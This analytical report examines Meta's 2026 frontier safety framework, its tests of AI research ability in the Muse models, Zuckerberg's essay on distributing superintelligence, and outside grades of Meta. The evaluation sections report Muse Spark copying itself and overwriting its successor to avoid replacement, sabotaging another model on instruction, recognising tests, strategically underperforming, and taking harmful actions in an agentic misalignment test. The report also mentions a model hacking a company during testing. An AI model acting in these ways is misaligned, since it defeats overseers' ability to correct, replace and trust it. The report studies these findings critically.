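Several of Meta's additions resemble the requirements of California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, though Meta did not mention any law in its change log. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the figure Meta adopted in its definition of a frontier model. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and justify material changes. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and give employees an anonymous way to report dangers.

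Meta's protocol for employees covers any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, a phrase that also appears in SB 53. The law probably explains this wording and much of the new material on reporting, internal use and whistleblowers.

SB 53 is a weaker explanation for the AI research test. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, so Meta had a legal reason to consider loss of control. But the law does not require a threshold for research ability.

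The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but Meta declined to do so in July 2025. The code names loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must assess. It describes this risk as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, which is similar to Meta's current description. It also mentions self-improvement as a possible source of the risk.

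Meta's rule for reviewing the framework is even closer to the code. The company will update the framework every twelve months, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy or Meta's adherence to it has been "materially undermined". The code sets almost the same condition. Meta appears to have adopted parts of the code without accepting it as a commitment.

Meta had good reason to, because refusing to sign did not exempt it from the AI Act. Publishing the weights of a frontier model would not have exempted it either, because the Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

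The laws made a broader framework necessary or at least prudent, but Meta seems to have taken the test itself from its competitors. Google DeepMind had already set a threshold for AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and Meta used the same words and added a footnote on how to measure the acceleration.

### A new name in October 2026

Meta may have since written a third version of the framework, or only renamed the April one. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), dated 15 October, refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and says the model met the framework's thresholds for release. The announcement says the framework covers "the most severe risks" but does not list them or mention AI research.

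The April framework's basic structure seems to have remained in place until at least that week. Muse Wonder's model card, which Help Net Security described on 13 October, covers the same three risk domains and uses the same risk levels as the framework. These similarities make a complete replacement unlikely, but they do not show whether Meta has changed the research test or decided that the danger includes what other organisations do with its weights.

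## What Muse Spark's tests found about AI research ability

Meta first applied the April 2026 framework to Muse Spark, its first flagship model without open weights, which it launched on 8 April. People could use the model in Meta AI, the company's assistant, but could not download it. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its training methods, which Meta claimed could match Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the computing power. Meta described Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which it would confirm that the methods worked at each generation before building a larger model.

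Meta explained more fully why Muse Spark was safe to use in Meta AI than why it withheld the weights. Its general reasons for withholding weights dated from July 2025, when Zuckerberg cited safety, the size of the largest models and the risk of helping competitors. Size was a weak reason here because Meta planned much larger models. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a commercial motive. Meta was giving selected developers a private preview of an interface to the model, which would let Meta compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. The article called the change to closed weights a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

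Meta's test results would also have supported a safety reason for not releasing the weights. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta rated the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and moderate or lower afterwards. The safeguards were refusals, systems to deter persistent misuse and monitoring of users over time, all of which depend on Meta running the model. Meta also assumed that users had no access to the weights, so it did not test what someone could do by retraining the model. It could not have justified an open release on this evidence. The obstacle was the weapons risk, though, because Meta rated loss of control, the domain that includes AI research, moderate or lower even before safeguards.

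### What Meta tested in April

The report is dated 28 April, almost three weeks after the launch. Meta tested Muse Spark on software engineering, machine-learning engineering and complete research projects to find out whether the model could speed up AI development.

Meta tested software engineering with the hard part of SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real programming tasks that would each take a professional more than an hour. Muse Spark solved 42.9% of them, below the roughly 50% that Meta considered a sign of the engineering skill needed to start automating research. The framework's checkpoint refers to tasks of two hours or more, but Meta gave no score for tasks of that length. Muse Spark probably fell short of the checkpoint, since a model that fails most of the shorter tasks is unlikely to complete longer ones consistently.

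Meta tested machine-learning engineering with 30 tasks from MLE-Bench, a set of past contests from the website Kaggle. In each task, the AI has to prepare data and train a model, and it wins a medal if its result would have placed high enough among the human entrants. Muse Spark won a medal in 15.8% of its attempts, far below Meta's threshold of 60%. Meta had planned ten runs of the benchmark but completed only four for Muse Spark because of infrastructure problems.

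Muse Spark had 24 hours for each contest and used just under four on average. Meta took this as evidence that the model could not manage long, open-ended work alone. It might also mean that Meta's scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working, let it stop too soon. OpenAI had reported 23.3% for GPT-5.4 on the same tasks, while Meta measured 18.6% and attributed the difference to the scaffold. In its framework, Meta promises to look for failures that would be easy to fix, and stopping this early is an obvious candidate.

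Meta's most realistic test was AIRS-Bench, which has 20 tasks taken from machine-learning papers in fields such as language, mathematics and biochemistry. The model receives no starting code and must come up with an idea, run experiments and improve on the results. Meta ran each task ten times, for 24 hours on a single chip. Muse Spark averaged 0.65 on a scale where 0 matches the worst working solution and 1 matches the best published human result. It beat the best human result on five tasks, though on two of those in fewer than half of its attempts.

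Meta ran the same tests on three competing models and also compared their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.0% | 75.1% | 65.4% | 68.7% |
| MLE-Bench, any medal | 15.8% | 18.6% | 52.0% | 40.7% |
| AIRS-Bench, average score | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Muse Spark had the lowest score in every row. The gap on MLE-Bench may be smaller than it looks, because Meta found signs that Claude and Gemini had memorized winning solutions from their training data. On AIRS-Bench, Muse Spark and each of its competitors beat the best human result on five tasks, with about the same consistency. Meta called Muse Spark's research skills "nascent", but by this measure they were close to those of the best models available.

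The moderate rating is still believable. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's research and development in February 2026. A somewhat weaker model was unlikely to be speeding up Meta's research so much that Meta could no longer test its models in time.

### A more powerful version without a new test

On 3 June Meta released a version of Muse Spark that uses several agents and much more computing power to reason about each question. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) contains no new test of AI research. Meta ruled out the acceleration scenario because people could use the model only through a chat window, where it had no tools for running experiments.

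This is a good argument about Meta's customers, but the framework also covers internal use. The acceleration scenario depends on whether Meta's researchers could connect the system to their code and chips. For cyberattacks, Meta pointed out that its April tests had already assumed access to tools, and argued that the extra agents would not help much for the same amount of computation. It made neither argument for AI research, where several agents that can divide up a project and check each other's work might do better than one.

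### Muse Spark 1.1 passes a threshold

Meta could not use the chat-window argument for its next version, Muse Spark 1.1, released on 9 July, because outside developers could connect it to tools and have it work as an agent. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) reports that the model solved 24 of the 42 hard SWE-Bench tasks (57%) at least once. The April score of 42.9% corresponds to 18 of 42.

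Counting a task as solved after a single success is appropriate for a first filter, but it is lenient, since the framework's standard is whether a model completes such tasks consistently. Meta treated the result as passing one of its checkpoint thresholds and went on to further tests. But the tasks were again longer than one hour, not necessarily two, so the result does not show that version 1.1 met the two-hour standard.

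In the further tests, version 1.1 trailed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or both on coding, and matched or trailed the best competitor on longer tasks. Its AIRS-Bench average rose to 0.77, compared with 0.87 for GPT-5.5 and 0.84 for Claude Opus 4.8, and it beat the best human result on seven of the 20 tasks. Competitors' models had scored about 0.77 in Meta's April tests, which suggests that Meta was roughly one generation behind. Meta concluded that version 1.1 could not reliably carry out key research tasks over a sustained period, and again rated loss-of-control risk as moderate or lower.

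The conclusion may well be right, but these tests are not the enhanced test the framework describes. The loss-of-control chapter reports no tasks drawn from the work of Meta's senior research engineers, no measurement of the pace of AI progress, and no MLE-Bench score. In April, MLE-Bench had been one of the two tests with a numerical threshold, and the one that most directly measured skill at training models.

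Meta used AIRS-Bench to argue that version 1.1 was still well below human level, but the benchmark defines human level as the best published result. Few senior engineers could beat the published record in 20 different fields with a day for each, so a model could fall well short on AIRS-Bench and still do a senior engineer's job. Trailing GPT-5.5 and Claude is also weak evidence of safety, because it shows only how Meta compared with its competitors.

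### Why the ratings differed between domains

In its ratings before safeguards, Meta could not rule out that version 1.1 had reached the high level for cyberattacks, and it kept the high rating for chemical and biological weapons. The rating for loss of control could still be moderate because Meta judges each domain by its own threat scenarios. A model can help someone produce a weapon by answering questions about laboratory work, which Muse Spark did substantially better than human experts in April, but to take over AI research it would have to work for long periods without help.

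The domains also differ in how Meta handles doubt. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the model's score rose from 65.4% to 92.9% between the two versions. On two much harder tests, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench, version 1.1 succeeded less than 1% of the time. Meta still would not rule out the high level, which fits the framework's provisional high rating for models that do well on simple hacking challenges.

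Loss of control has no provisional rating. Version 1.1 passed a first threshold there too, but Meta rated it moderate because further tests did not show that it was dangerous. If Meta had treated AI research like hacking, the 24 solved tasks would have led to a provisional high rating, and Meta would have needed either stronger evidence from the enhanced test or safeguards against the model's use in research. The loss-of-control approach is easier to pass, even though its tests are less mature.

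### How close the tests came to research at Meta

Meta's own staff ran the tests of AI research ability, and Alexandr Wang, the head of the laboratory that built Muse Spark, helped set the model's risk level. Outside organisations contributed to other parts of the evaluation, including SecureBio, which helped develop some of the biology tests, and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models and tested Muse Spark's behaviour.

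One of Apollo's tests did involve AI research. Apollo instructed Muse Spark to sabotage another model by retraining it to behave maliciously, and Muse Spark completed several short tasks of this kind. In a different test, Apollo gave the model a strong incentive to avoid being replaced, and it often copied itself to another server and overwrote its successor. Meta published these findings as preliminary and did not use them to set the rating, because the scenarios were artificial and lacked realistic monitoring. That objection is fair for the copying test, which measured how the model tends to behave, but weaker for the sabotage test, which measured what it is able to do.

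Meta acknowledged that most of its benchmarks consist of separate, well-defined tasks with clear measures of success. Real research at Meta involves deciding which questions are worth asking and running large-model experiments that may need thousands of chips. In the tests, Muse Spark had one chip and a fixed goal. Meta also noted that more computing power or a different scaffold might change the scores, and that some public tasks could have appeared in the training data, which would inflate the model's scores.

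The best evidence would have been figures on how much Meta's own researchers relied on Muse models and how much time they saved. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures of this kind. Meta already had an agent writing programs for its chips when it launched Muse Spark, but the loss-of-control chapters contain no such figures.

Meta's published numbers also contain small inconsistencies. In April, Meta put the share of Muse Spark's AIRS-Bench attempts that produced working code at 88% in a table and 86.4% in the text. In July, it listed Gemini 3.1 Pro's average on the benchmark as 0.83 and cited the April report, which gives 0.78. Neither difference would change a rating, but outsiders have only these numbers to rely on.

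### What happens when a model recognises a test

Apollo found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. In its reasoning, the model referred to scenarios as "alignment tests", named Apollo and gave being tested as a reason to behave well. Apollo told Meta that this made it hard to distinguish good behaviour from an attempt to pass the test.

Meta then searched the model's reasoning in its behaviour tests for signs that it suspected a test. Muse Spark did so in 17.6% of cases on public benchmarks but in only 1% on tests Meta had kept to itself, possibly because it had read about the public ones during training. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set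 of behaviour tests. The companies used different tests, so the rates are not directly comparable. The Institute concludes that developers can't rely mainly on testing before release and also need staged deployment and live monitoring. Developers that publish a model's weights can make little use of staged deployment or live monitoring.

A model that recognises a test might also deliberately do badly to appear harmless, which would lower its ability scores. Meta checked for this by telling Muse Spark that it would be shut down if it proved too capable. Its accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant on two of six sets of questions. When Meta instructed the model to underperform, its accuracy fell by about 32 points. So Muse Spark was able to hide its abilities but showed only a slight tendency to do so without instructions.

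All these questions were about chemistry and biology. Meta did not report the same check for the software and research tasks, so it has only indirect evidence that the AI research scores reflect the model's real ability. There is no particular reason to doubt them, though. A programming task looks much less like a safety test than a question about pathogens, and Muse Spark's research scores were in line with its general coding ability.

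The Agentic Misalignment test gives further reason to be less confident in the model's behaviour. It places a model in a simulated company where doing harm could protect its goals or keep it from being replaced. Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Muse Spark's rate is within the framework's 50% limit, though the margin of error extends to 52.5%. The result did not affect its rating, because Meta applies the limit only to models that are better at programming. However, a model that was much better at programming would also have been within the limit with the same score.

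Version 1.1 appeared to do much better on the same test, scoring 1.1%. However, Meta found that the model mentioned being tested in about 79% of the runs and behaved significantly differently in the rest. Meta wrote that the model took harmful actions in about 4% of cases even when it was aware of the test. That can't be right if the other two figures are correct, because 4% of 79% is more than 1.1%. The figures would fit if the 4% came from runs in which the model did not mention a test. In that case, it behaved worse when it showed no sign of suspecting a test, though still far better than its predecessor.

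### An incident, a delay and Muse Wonder

In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company during a misconfigured test. The incident is relevant to how Meta handles capable models before release, though it is not evidence about the model's research ability. The preparedness reports mainly assess the risk once customers can use a model, whereas this harm came from testing.

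A month later, according to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta had reported no such decision in 2025, so the delay is a significant change if his account is complete. His account would be more convincing if it included the test results that led to the delay.

Meta released its most capable models to date, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) promised a full report with more safety evaluations "soon", but developers could use Muse Wonder immediately. Help Net Security reported that Meta's model card rated the risk of loss of control as moderate or lower with protections in place. It gave no scores for AI research.

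Those scores matter more for Muse Wonder than they did for Muse Spark. Meta trained the new models on long-running tasks to support work on software projects, and designed them to keep going when a task gets hard, try other approaches and recover from errors. In April, Meta had cited Muse Spark's tendency to stop early as a reason to think it could not do research alone. Help Net Security also reported that Muse Wonder Full did better on combined tests of agents, memory and coding than the trend in earlier Muse Spark versions predicted. Version 1.1 had already passed one of Meta's thresholds in July, so a further jump in coding and persistence could plausibly bring a model to the two-hour checkpoint. Meta released Muse Wonder before publishing the evidence that would show whether it had reached that checkpoint.

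## What Meta opened and what it kept closed in 2026

The same week it launched Muse Wonder, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of a model it had first offered in August. It had already released the weights of a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer. As of mid-October, Meta was keeping its strongest models on its own servers.

| | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full |
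|---|---|---|---|
| Released in 2026 | 10 August | 15 October | Week of 12 October |
| Weights | Open | Open | Closed |
| Terms | Apache 2.0 licence | Muse Model License, with limits on commercial use | Paid access through Meta |
| Safeguards | Training to refuse harmful requests and confirm irreversible actions | Extra safety training for use without Meta's filters | Safety training and filters that Meta runs |
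| Safety results | Model card | Model card, with a full report promised | Model card, with a full report promised |

### Muse Glimmer

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer. ICT Business reported that Meta distilled it from Muse Spark 1.2 and released it under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. According to Axios, Meta described it as "one of the highest-performing models of its size". This compares it only with other small models, and the best Chinese open models are many times larger.

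The model card reproduced in Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* says Glimmer was trained to refuse harmful requests, to ask before doing anything irreversible and to resist instructions hidden in the material it reads. The card also lists loss of control among the risks Meta considered. Loss of control covers several dangers, so a rating for the whole domain would not show how well Glimmer can do AI research.

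Meta was probably not required to publish a preparedness report for this model, because the April framework is unlikely to cover a small copy of Muse Spark 1.2. Leaving the report out is reasonable, since a model this size would have difficulty running a research project alone.

### Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open is a much bigger step. It has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and can take in about a million tokens (pieces of words) at once. Meta said the model could run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, each with 512 gigabytes of memory. People without those machines can rent access from companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, which run the model on their own servers.

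Meta called Muse Spark Open "the most capable US open-weight model to date". The limit to US models suggests that it did not beat the best Chinese open models, since Meta would have had good reason to advertise that. In September, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, claimed that Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of any current Chinese model, but Constantin warned that such comparisons are hard to check. Wang also called version 1.3 Meta's biggest improvement in performance so far. Muse Spark Open comes from the previous version, so it was probably well behind the frontier when it came out.

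The gap between Muse Spark Open and version 1.3 may be easier to close than readers would expect from the version numbers. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta staff, explains that the two share a base model. A base model comes from the first and largest stage of training, before a developer teaches the model to follow instructions and do particular jobs. In early September, Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of version 1.3. Six weeks later, it published a model built on the same base, so a skilled recipient trying to match version 1.3 would have to work out the later training.

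Meta gave the open version more safety training to resist misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". This should help when a careless company puts the model into an app without adding filters. It helps much less against a determined attacker, because Meta announced in the same post software support for retraining the model, including by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. Laboratories could use this method to make the model better at AI research, and criminals to train away its refusals. Ordinary developers need these tools too, and others would soon have built them if Meta had not.

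Version 1.1 had needed safeguards in July because of its cyber and weapons risks. An open model has to be safe enough without Meta's filters and, under the April framework, without relying on refusals. In the release announcement, Meta wrote that Muse Spark Open "met the thresholds our framework requires for release", but did not explain what had changed since July. Harder tests might have ruled out the dangers, or Meta might have given the extra safety training more weight than its framework allows.

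The announcement reports no result for AI research either. Version 1.1 had already passed one of Meta's first thresholds for that ability. Muse Spark Open comes from a later version that Meta trained for long coding projects, and it can start other agents and divide work among them. Meta therefore had good reason to run its harder research test before release. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

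Meta had made the same promise for Muse Wonder, but a late report matters more for an open model, which Meta cannot withdraw.

### Muse Wonder and Wang's explanation

Muse Wonder brought Meta close to the best closed models. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*, Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53, and the standard Muse Wonder scored 52.

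Some of Meta's other comparisons deserve less weight. Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d'IA « frontier »* reports that Meta designed the memory and persistence tests itself and did not adapt its prompts or tools for competitors' models. Even so, the Muse family, which had trailed on every comparison of research ability in April, now included one of the strongest models available. Muse Wonder is the first Muse model whose weights could plausibly have given well-equipped laboratories something they lacked.

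Muse Wonder Full was also much better at hacking than Muse Spark 1.1. Clubic reports that it captured 92 flags on the ExploitGym test, where each flag is a hidden code that shows the model has broken into a program. It used the flaw the test's designers expected in only 21 cases and exploited different flaws in the other 71. Muse Spark 1.1 had succeeded in less than 1% of its attempts on the same test in July. Meta's final rating for Muse Wonder Full was moderate or lower in every domain, but it relied on filters that a downloaded copy of the model would not include.

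Wang gave a broader reason for keeping the model closed. TechCentral.ie, citing Bloomberg, reports that he said Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. He added that Meta wanted to keep offering good open alternatives.

In his July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg promised only to be careful about open-sourcing, and he balanced this with a commitment to "empower people as much as possible" (Fortune, 2025). Wang's statement is firmer and applies to existing models. It makes closed weights the normal choice for Meta's best model, whereas the letter still allowed an open release after careful review.

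Wang named performance as a reason alongside security. This could mean that the models are too capable or too valuable to give away, or that they work best on Meta's own systems. Meta has a commercial reason to keep them closed, because publishing the weights would let other hosting companies offer the same models for less. Clubic reports that Muse Wonder costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, while Muse Wonder Full is included in subscriptions at $50 or $200 a month. Wang's two reasons are therefore closer to what Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 than to Zuckerberg's letter, which mentioned only safety.

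A rule that keeps Meta's "most advanced" models closed also depends on what else Meta has built. Once a successor replaces Muse Wonder, the rule will no longer be a reason to keep Muse Wonder closed, even though that model will still be just as good at AI research and hacking. Delaying release would still have some value, because it gives people time to fix software flaws and lets Meta learn from real use. But if a model can do AI research, a delay protects people only if the world can cope with that ability a few months later. A threshold for the ability itself would be more reliable.

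### Zuckerberg's case for giving superintelligence to everyone

Zuckerberg's emphasis had been very different on the day Meta released Muse Glimmer. In *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay of about 6,500 words, he argued that the main danger of superintelligence is who controls it. He expected everyone else to be worse off if a few people, companies or governments controlled it, or if an AI controlled itself. He told Axios that centralisation worried him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about".

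He rejects the hope that researchers can build one benevolent superintelligence. He argues that people want incompatible things, so a single system would have to favour some people over others. He would rather have many people and businesses use agents with different goals, which would compete with and restrain one another as people do in a market or a democracy.

Zuckerberg illustrates this with a lawyer. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he thinks, courts would decide cases more fairly than they do now, when one side can often afford much better representation. Similarly, he argues that a single owner of a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix security flaws.

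Zuckerberg thinks the worst case is a laboratory that trains powerful models and keeps them to itself. He called open source important for preventing centralisation and promised that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". His argument is serious because concentrated power is dangerous even when well-meaning people hold it, and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking a company's claims about itself.

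That promise allows for closed models, because Zuckerberg uses "distribution" mainly to mean free or cheap access to Meta's agents, which people can have without the weights. Muse Wonder doesn't contradict the essay, since developers can use the model, though they cannot run it without Meta. TechCentral.ie contrasts Meta's decision with Zuckerberg's podcast remark that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. A model that customers can use is not secret, but the company that hosts it can change it or cut them off, so a good deal of power stays with that company.

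The essay is less convincing about how to handle mistakes. Meta's chief executive proposes that laboratories keep reducing the chemical and biological weapons risks in their models while governments restrict the physical materials, and that society adjust its strategy if harmful cases begin to appear. A company can adjust quickly only if it hosts its model rather than publishing the weights.

### What he wrote about self-improvement

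Zuckerberg also discusses recursive self-improvement directly, which he had not done in his 2025 letter. He describes a dilemma that arises once AI systems can improve themselves without help. A laboratory that does not let its system spend substantial computing power on self-improvement will fall behind, but a system that does improve itself could get far ahead of everyone else.

As a theoretical example, Zuckerberg suggests that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If each 1% of the world's computing power counts as one unit, a laboratory with 1% would then have the equivalent of 100 units, compared with 99 for everyone else combined. Its advantage would last until others made the same improvement. Zuckerberg acknowledges that this could produce the single dominant superintelligence he fears.

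The simplest way to prevent this, he writes, is for several laboratories to reach self-improvement at around the same time. But he doubts that anyone can count on those systems being benevolent, so he says Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies must also build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while still using "the significant majority" of it for people's own goals.

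This plan depends on data centres and on how companies divide their capacity, and publishing weights plays no direct part in it. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg returned to the division of capacity in September. He said Meta was using most of its computing power to serve users rather than to advance its own systems, and suggested that other laboratories offer similar guarantees.

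Such a guarantee would be useful if outsiders could check it, but a majority share is a weak limit. A company that used 60% of an enormous data centre's computing power to serve its users would still have 40% for self-improvement, possibly more than most competitors had in total. A 100-fold gain in efficiency, as in the example, would make the problem worse, because even a small share could be enough.

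Zuckerberg expects companies to have solved alignment with individuals' interests by the time billions of people trust personal agents. But people would learn little from a dependable shopping assistant about an AI that designs its own successor. He writes that an AI that recursively improves itself is "by definition" pursuing its own goals. He does not consider this inherently harmful as long as people keep most of the power, but he wants laboratories to watch such systems closely and coordinate if one shows signs of harmful behaviour.

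### Whether an open AI researcher would spread power

Suppose Meta publishes the weights of a model that can do a skilled researcher's work. If a leading company has 100,000 chips available, a university group has 1,000, and each copy of the model needs ten chips for itself and its experiments, the company can run 10,000 copies and the university 100. Someone with two desktop computers might run one copy slowly, with no computing power left for experiments.

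The best argument for publishing is that the university, which had no artificial researchers before, now has 100 and can use them without Meta's permission. They could check a large company's claims, study safety problems that bring in no money or work on methods that need little computing power. They might also find a much more efficient way to train models. A tenfold gain, like the one Meta claims for its own methods, would let the university do what previously took 10,000 chips.

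Publishing could also help the organisations most able to challenge a leader. Some governments and cloud companies have many chips but weaker models. If they get an automated AI researcher when the leader does, several are more likely to reach self-improvement at around the same time, which is the balance Zuckerberg wants. If the model stayed closed, its owner could decide who competes. This possibility matters for anyone worried about a company or government gaining overwhelming power.

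However, the leading company still has 100 times as many researchers as the university. One excellent lawyer may be enough in a court case, but numbers matter much more in research, because 10,000 copies can try many more ideas than 100 can and have more chips to test them on. If the results improve the next model, the larger group gains from each round sooner. It can also adopt whatever the university publishes and apply it on a far larger scale.

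Zuckerberg relies on this advantage elsewhere in the essay. He expects police and other defenders to keep criminals in check because their greater computing power will let them get more intelligence "from the same models". He also supports export controls on chips to slow foreign competitors. According to TechCentral.ie, Wang told Bloomberg that he expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and considers that a good outcome. Sharing models with Chinese developers while restricting their chips makes sense if chips preserve the American lead, but then it is hard to argue that sharing the models will equalise power.

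Renting computing power gives smaller groups only limited help. Zuckerberg proposes auctioning capacity to people who want more than Meta's free service, to keep prices low and direct the capacity to where people value it most. But when chips are scarce, those who can pay more get more of the capacity. As CNA noted when Meta released Muse Spark Open, running such models at scale can also require significant computing resources and expertise.

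If efficiency matters more than the number of chips, publishing a model spreads both power and danger more widely. In Zuckerberg's example, a group with 1% of the world's computing power could overtake everyone else. Publishing the model gives more groups a chance to do this, including some that have not promised to use most of their capacity for ordinary people. Each would face the dilemma he describes, in which anyone who holds back falls behind.

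For a model that can do AI research, the argument from computing power seems stronger. Publishing the model would help universities and let more organisations with large data centres challenge Meta, but it would do little to put individuals on equal terms with the company. It would also make it harder for the challengers to agree to slow down. The case for publishing is better if one company is close to a lead that others couldn't close, because that company might then be more dangerous than the extra competitors.

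The models Meta has published do not yet fully test either argument. Muse Spark Open is too far behind to restrain the leading laboratories, and they have little need for it. It mainly benefits developers and organisations with weaker models of their own. Muse Wonder, which Meta kept closed, might have changed the balance more.

### The board's power over releases

In the same essay, Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Meta was therefore giving its independent board of directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release met them. He encouraged other laboratories to do something similar.

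This would add a welcome level of review above Wang, who helps set the risk ratings for models his own laboratory builds. Directors could ask why Muse Spark Open no longer posed the risks Meta had been unable to rule out in July, and require an answer before publication.

Zuckerberg left out details that determine how much the board can do. Its power to approve criteria is clear, but its power to review a release might mean stopping it or only commenting on it. He did not say whether the directors would hire their own experts, whether they would see the test results before release or whether Meta would publish their conclusions. Their independence is limited because they are Meta's own directors rather than an outside safety body, and any who opposed Zuckerberg would need his support to keep their seats at a company he describes as "founder-controlled".

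The promise covers release but not internal use. Zuckerberg did not promise the board a vote on how much computing power Meta devotes to AI self-improvement, although he treats that choice as critical to keeping people in control.

There is no public sign that the board has used its new power. Press coverage does not appear to mention any approved criteria or completed review. The October announcements of Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open refer to Meta's scaling framework but not to the board. The directors may have acted privately, but outsiders have no way to see this and so cannot credit Meta for it.

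In September Zuckerberg put more emphasis on outside experts. The Business Times' *Meta's Zuckerberg weighs in on AI safety; favours evaluators over slowdown* quotes him calling independent evaluators and advisers "industry best practice". He was responding to a debate in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of the most advanced systems. Zuckerberg preferred each company to act on its own, and noted that Meta had delayed Muse by several months without first asking others to do the same.

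A month earlier he had written that any policy delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk. The positions are compatible because he objects to a delay imposed on everyone but accepts one that a company chooses. But a company can decide against a voluntary delay, especially once a competitor gets ahead. His own account of the self-improvement dilemma suggests that the pressure to do so would be greatest when caution mattered most.

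### Reactions to the essay

The closest thing to outside support in the press came from Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group. In the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, Lane called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but agreed with him that open-source AI is important. He thought shared access would help people protect systems such as voting and public benefits from AI-assisted hacking.

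Lane objected that if everyone used systems Meta had designed, only Meta would benefit, even if those systems were fully open. He wanted support for open-source AI that did not depend on the interests of large companies. This is a fair criticism of an argument about dispersing power, particularly since Meta would run the agents it hopes to provide to billions of people. It applies less to Muse Glimmer, which others can run and modify without paying Meta or seeking its approval.

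Other writers were harsher about Zuckerberg's motives. Platformer called the essay "facile" and "self-serving", and 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* described the future he envisions as mainly good for Meta. Meta stands to gain from the policies he favours, including looser rules on training data and faster construction of data centres. That is a reason to examine his argument carefully, but it does not make concentrated power less dangerous.

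Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, asked what made Meta think that anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He pointed to recent cases in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies, and called on governments to pause advanced AI development. Zuckerberg would answer that many competing systems can restrain one another. But the recent break-ins happened while developers were testing their own models, and wider access would not have prevented a badly configured test. Competing systems also offer little protection if none of their owners can control them.

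In *The Future is for Everyone*, Daly challenged the choice Zuckerberg presents between control by a small elite and distribution by Meta. Governments could regulate high-risk uses, require independent audits, make companies liable for harm and pay for public research. Several of these measures would work alongside open weights. For example, a government could let Meta publish most models but require an independent test of research ability before Meta published one as capable as Muse Wonder.

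## How independent assessors scored Meta's frameworks

Two organisations have graded Meta's safety rules more than once. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose leader criticised Zuckerberg's essay, grades a company's safety work as a whole, while SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores the written framework. Both rate Meta well below Anthropic, and both have raised Meta's marks since it published its first framework. Neither separately marks coverage of automated AI research, but their criteria and comments allow a rough estimate of how much that coverage counted.

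### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute gave Meta an F in its first index, in December 2024, when Meta had no framework. Tom's Guide reported the results in *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The Institute's next two editions came out while Meta's 2025 framework was in force: the *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) and the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (December 2025). The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) was the first edition after Meta adopted its 2026 framework.

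| Edition | Meta's framework | Meta overall | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta on safety frameworks | Meta on existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | None | F (0.65) | C (2.13) | D+ (1.32) | D+ (1.55) | F | F |
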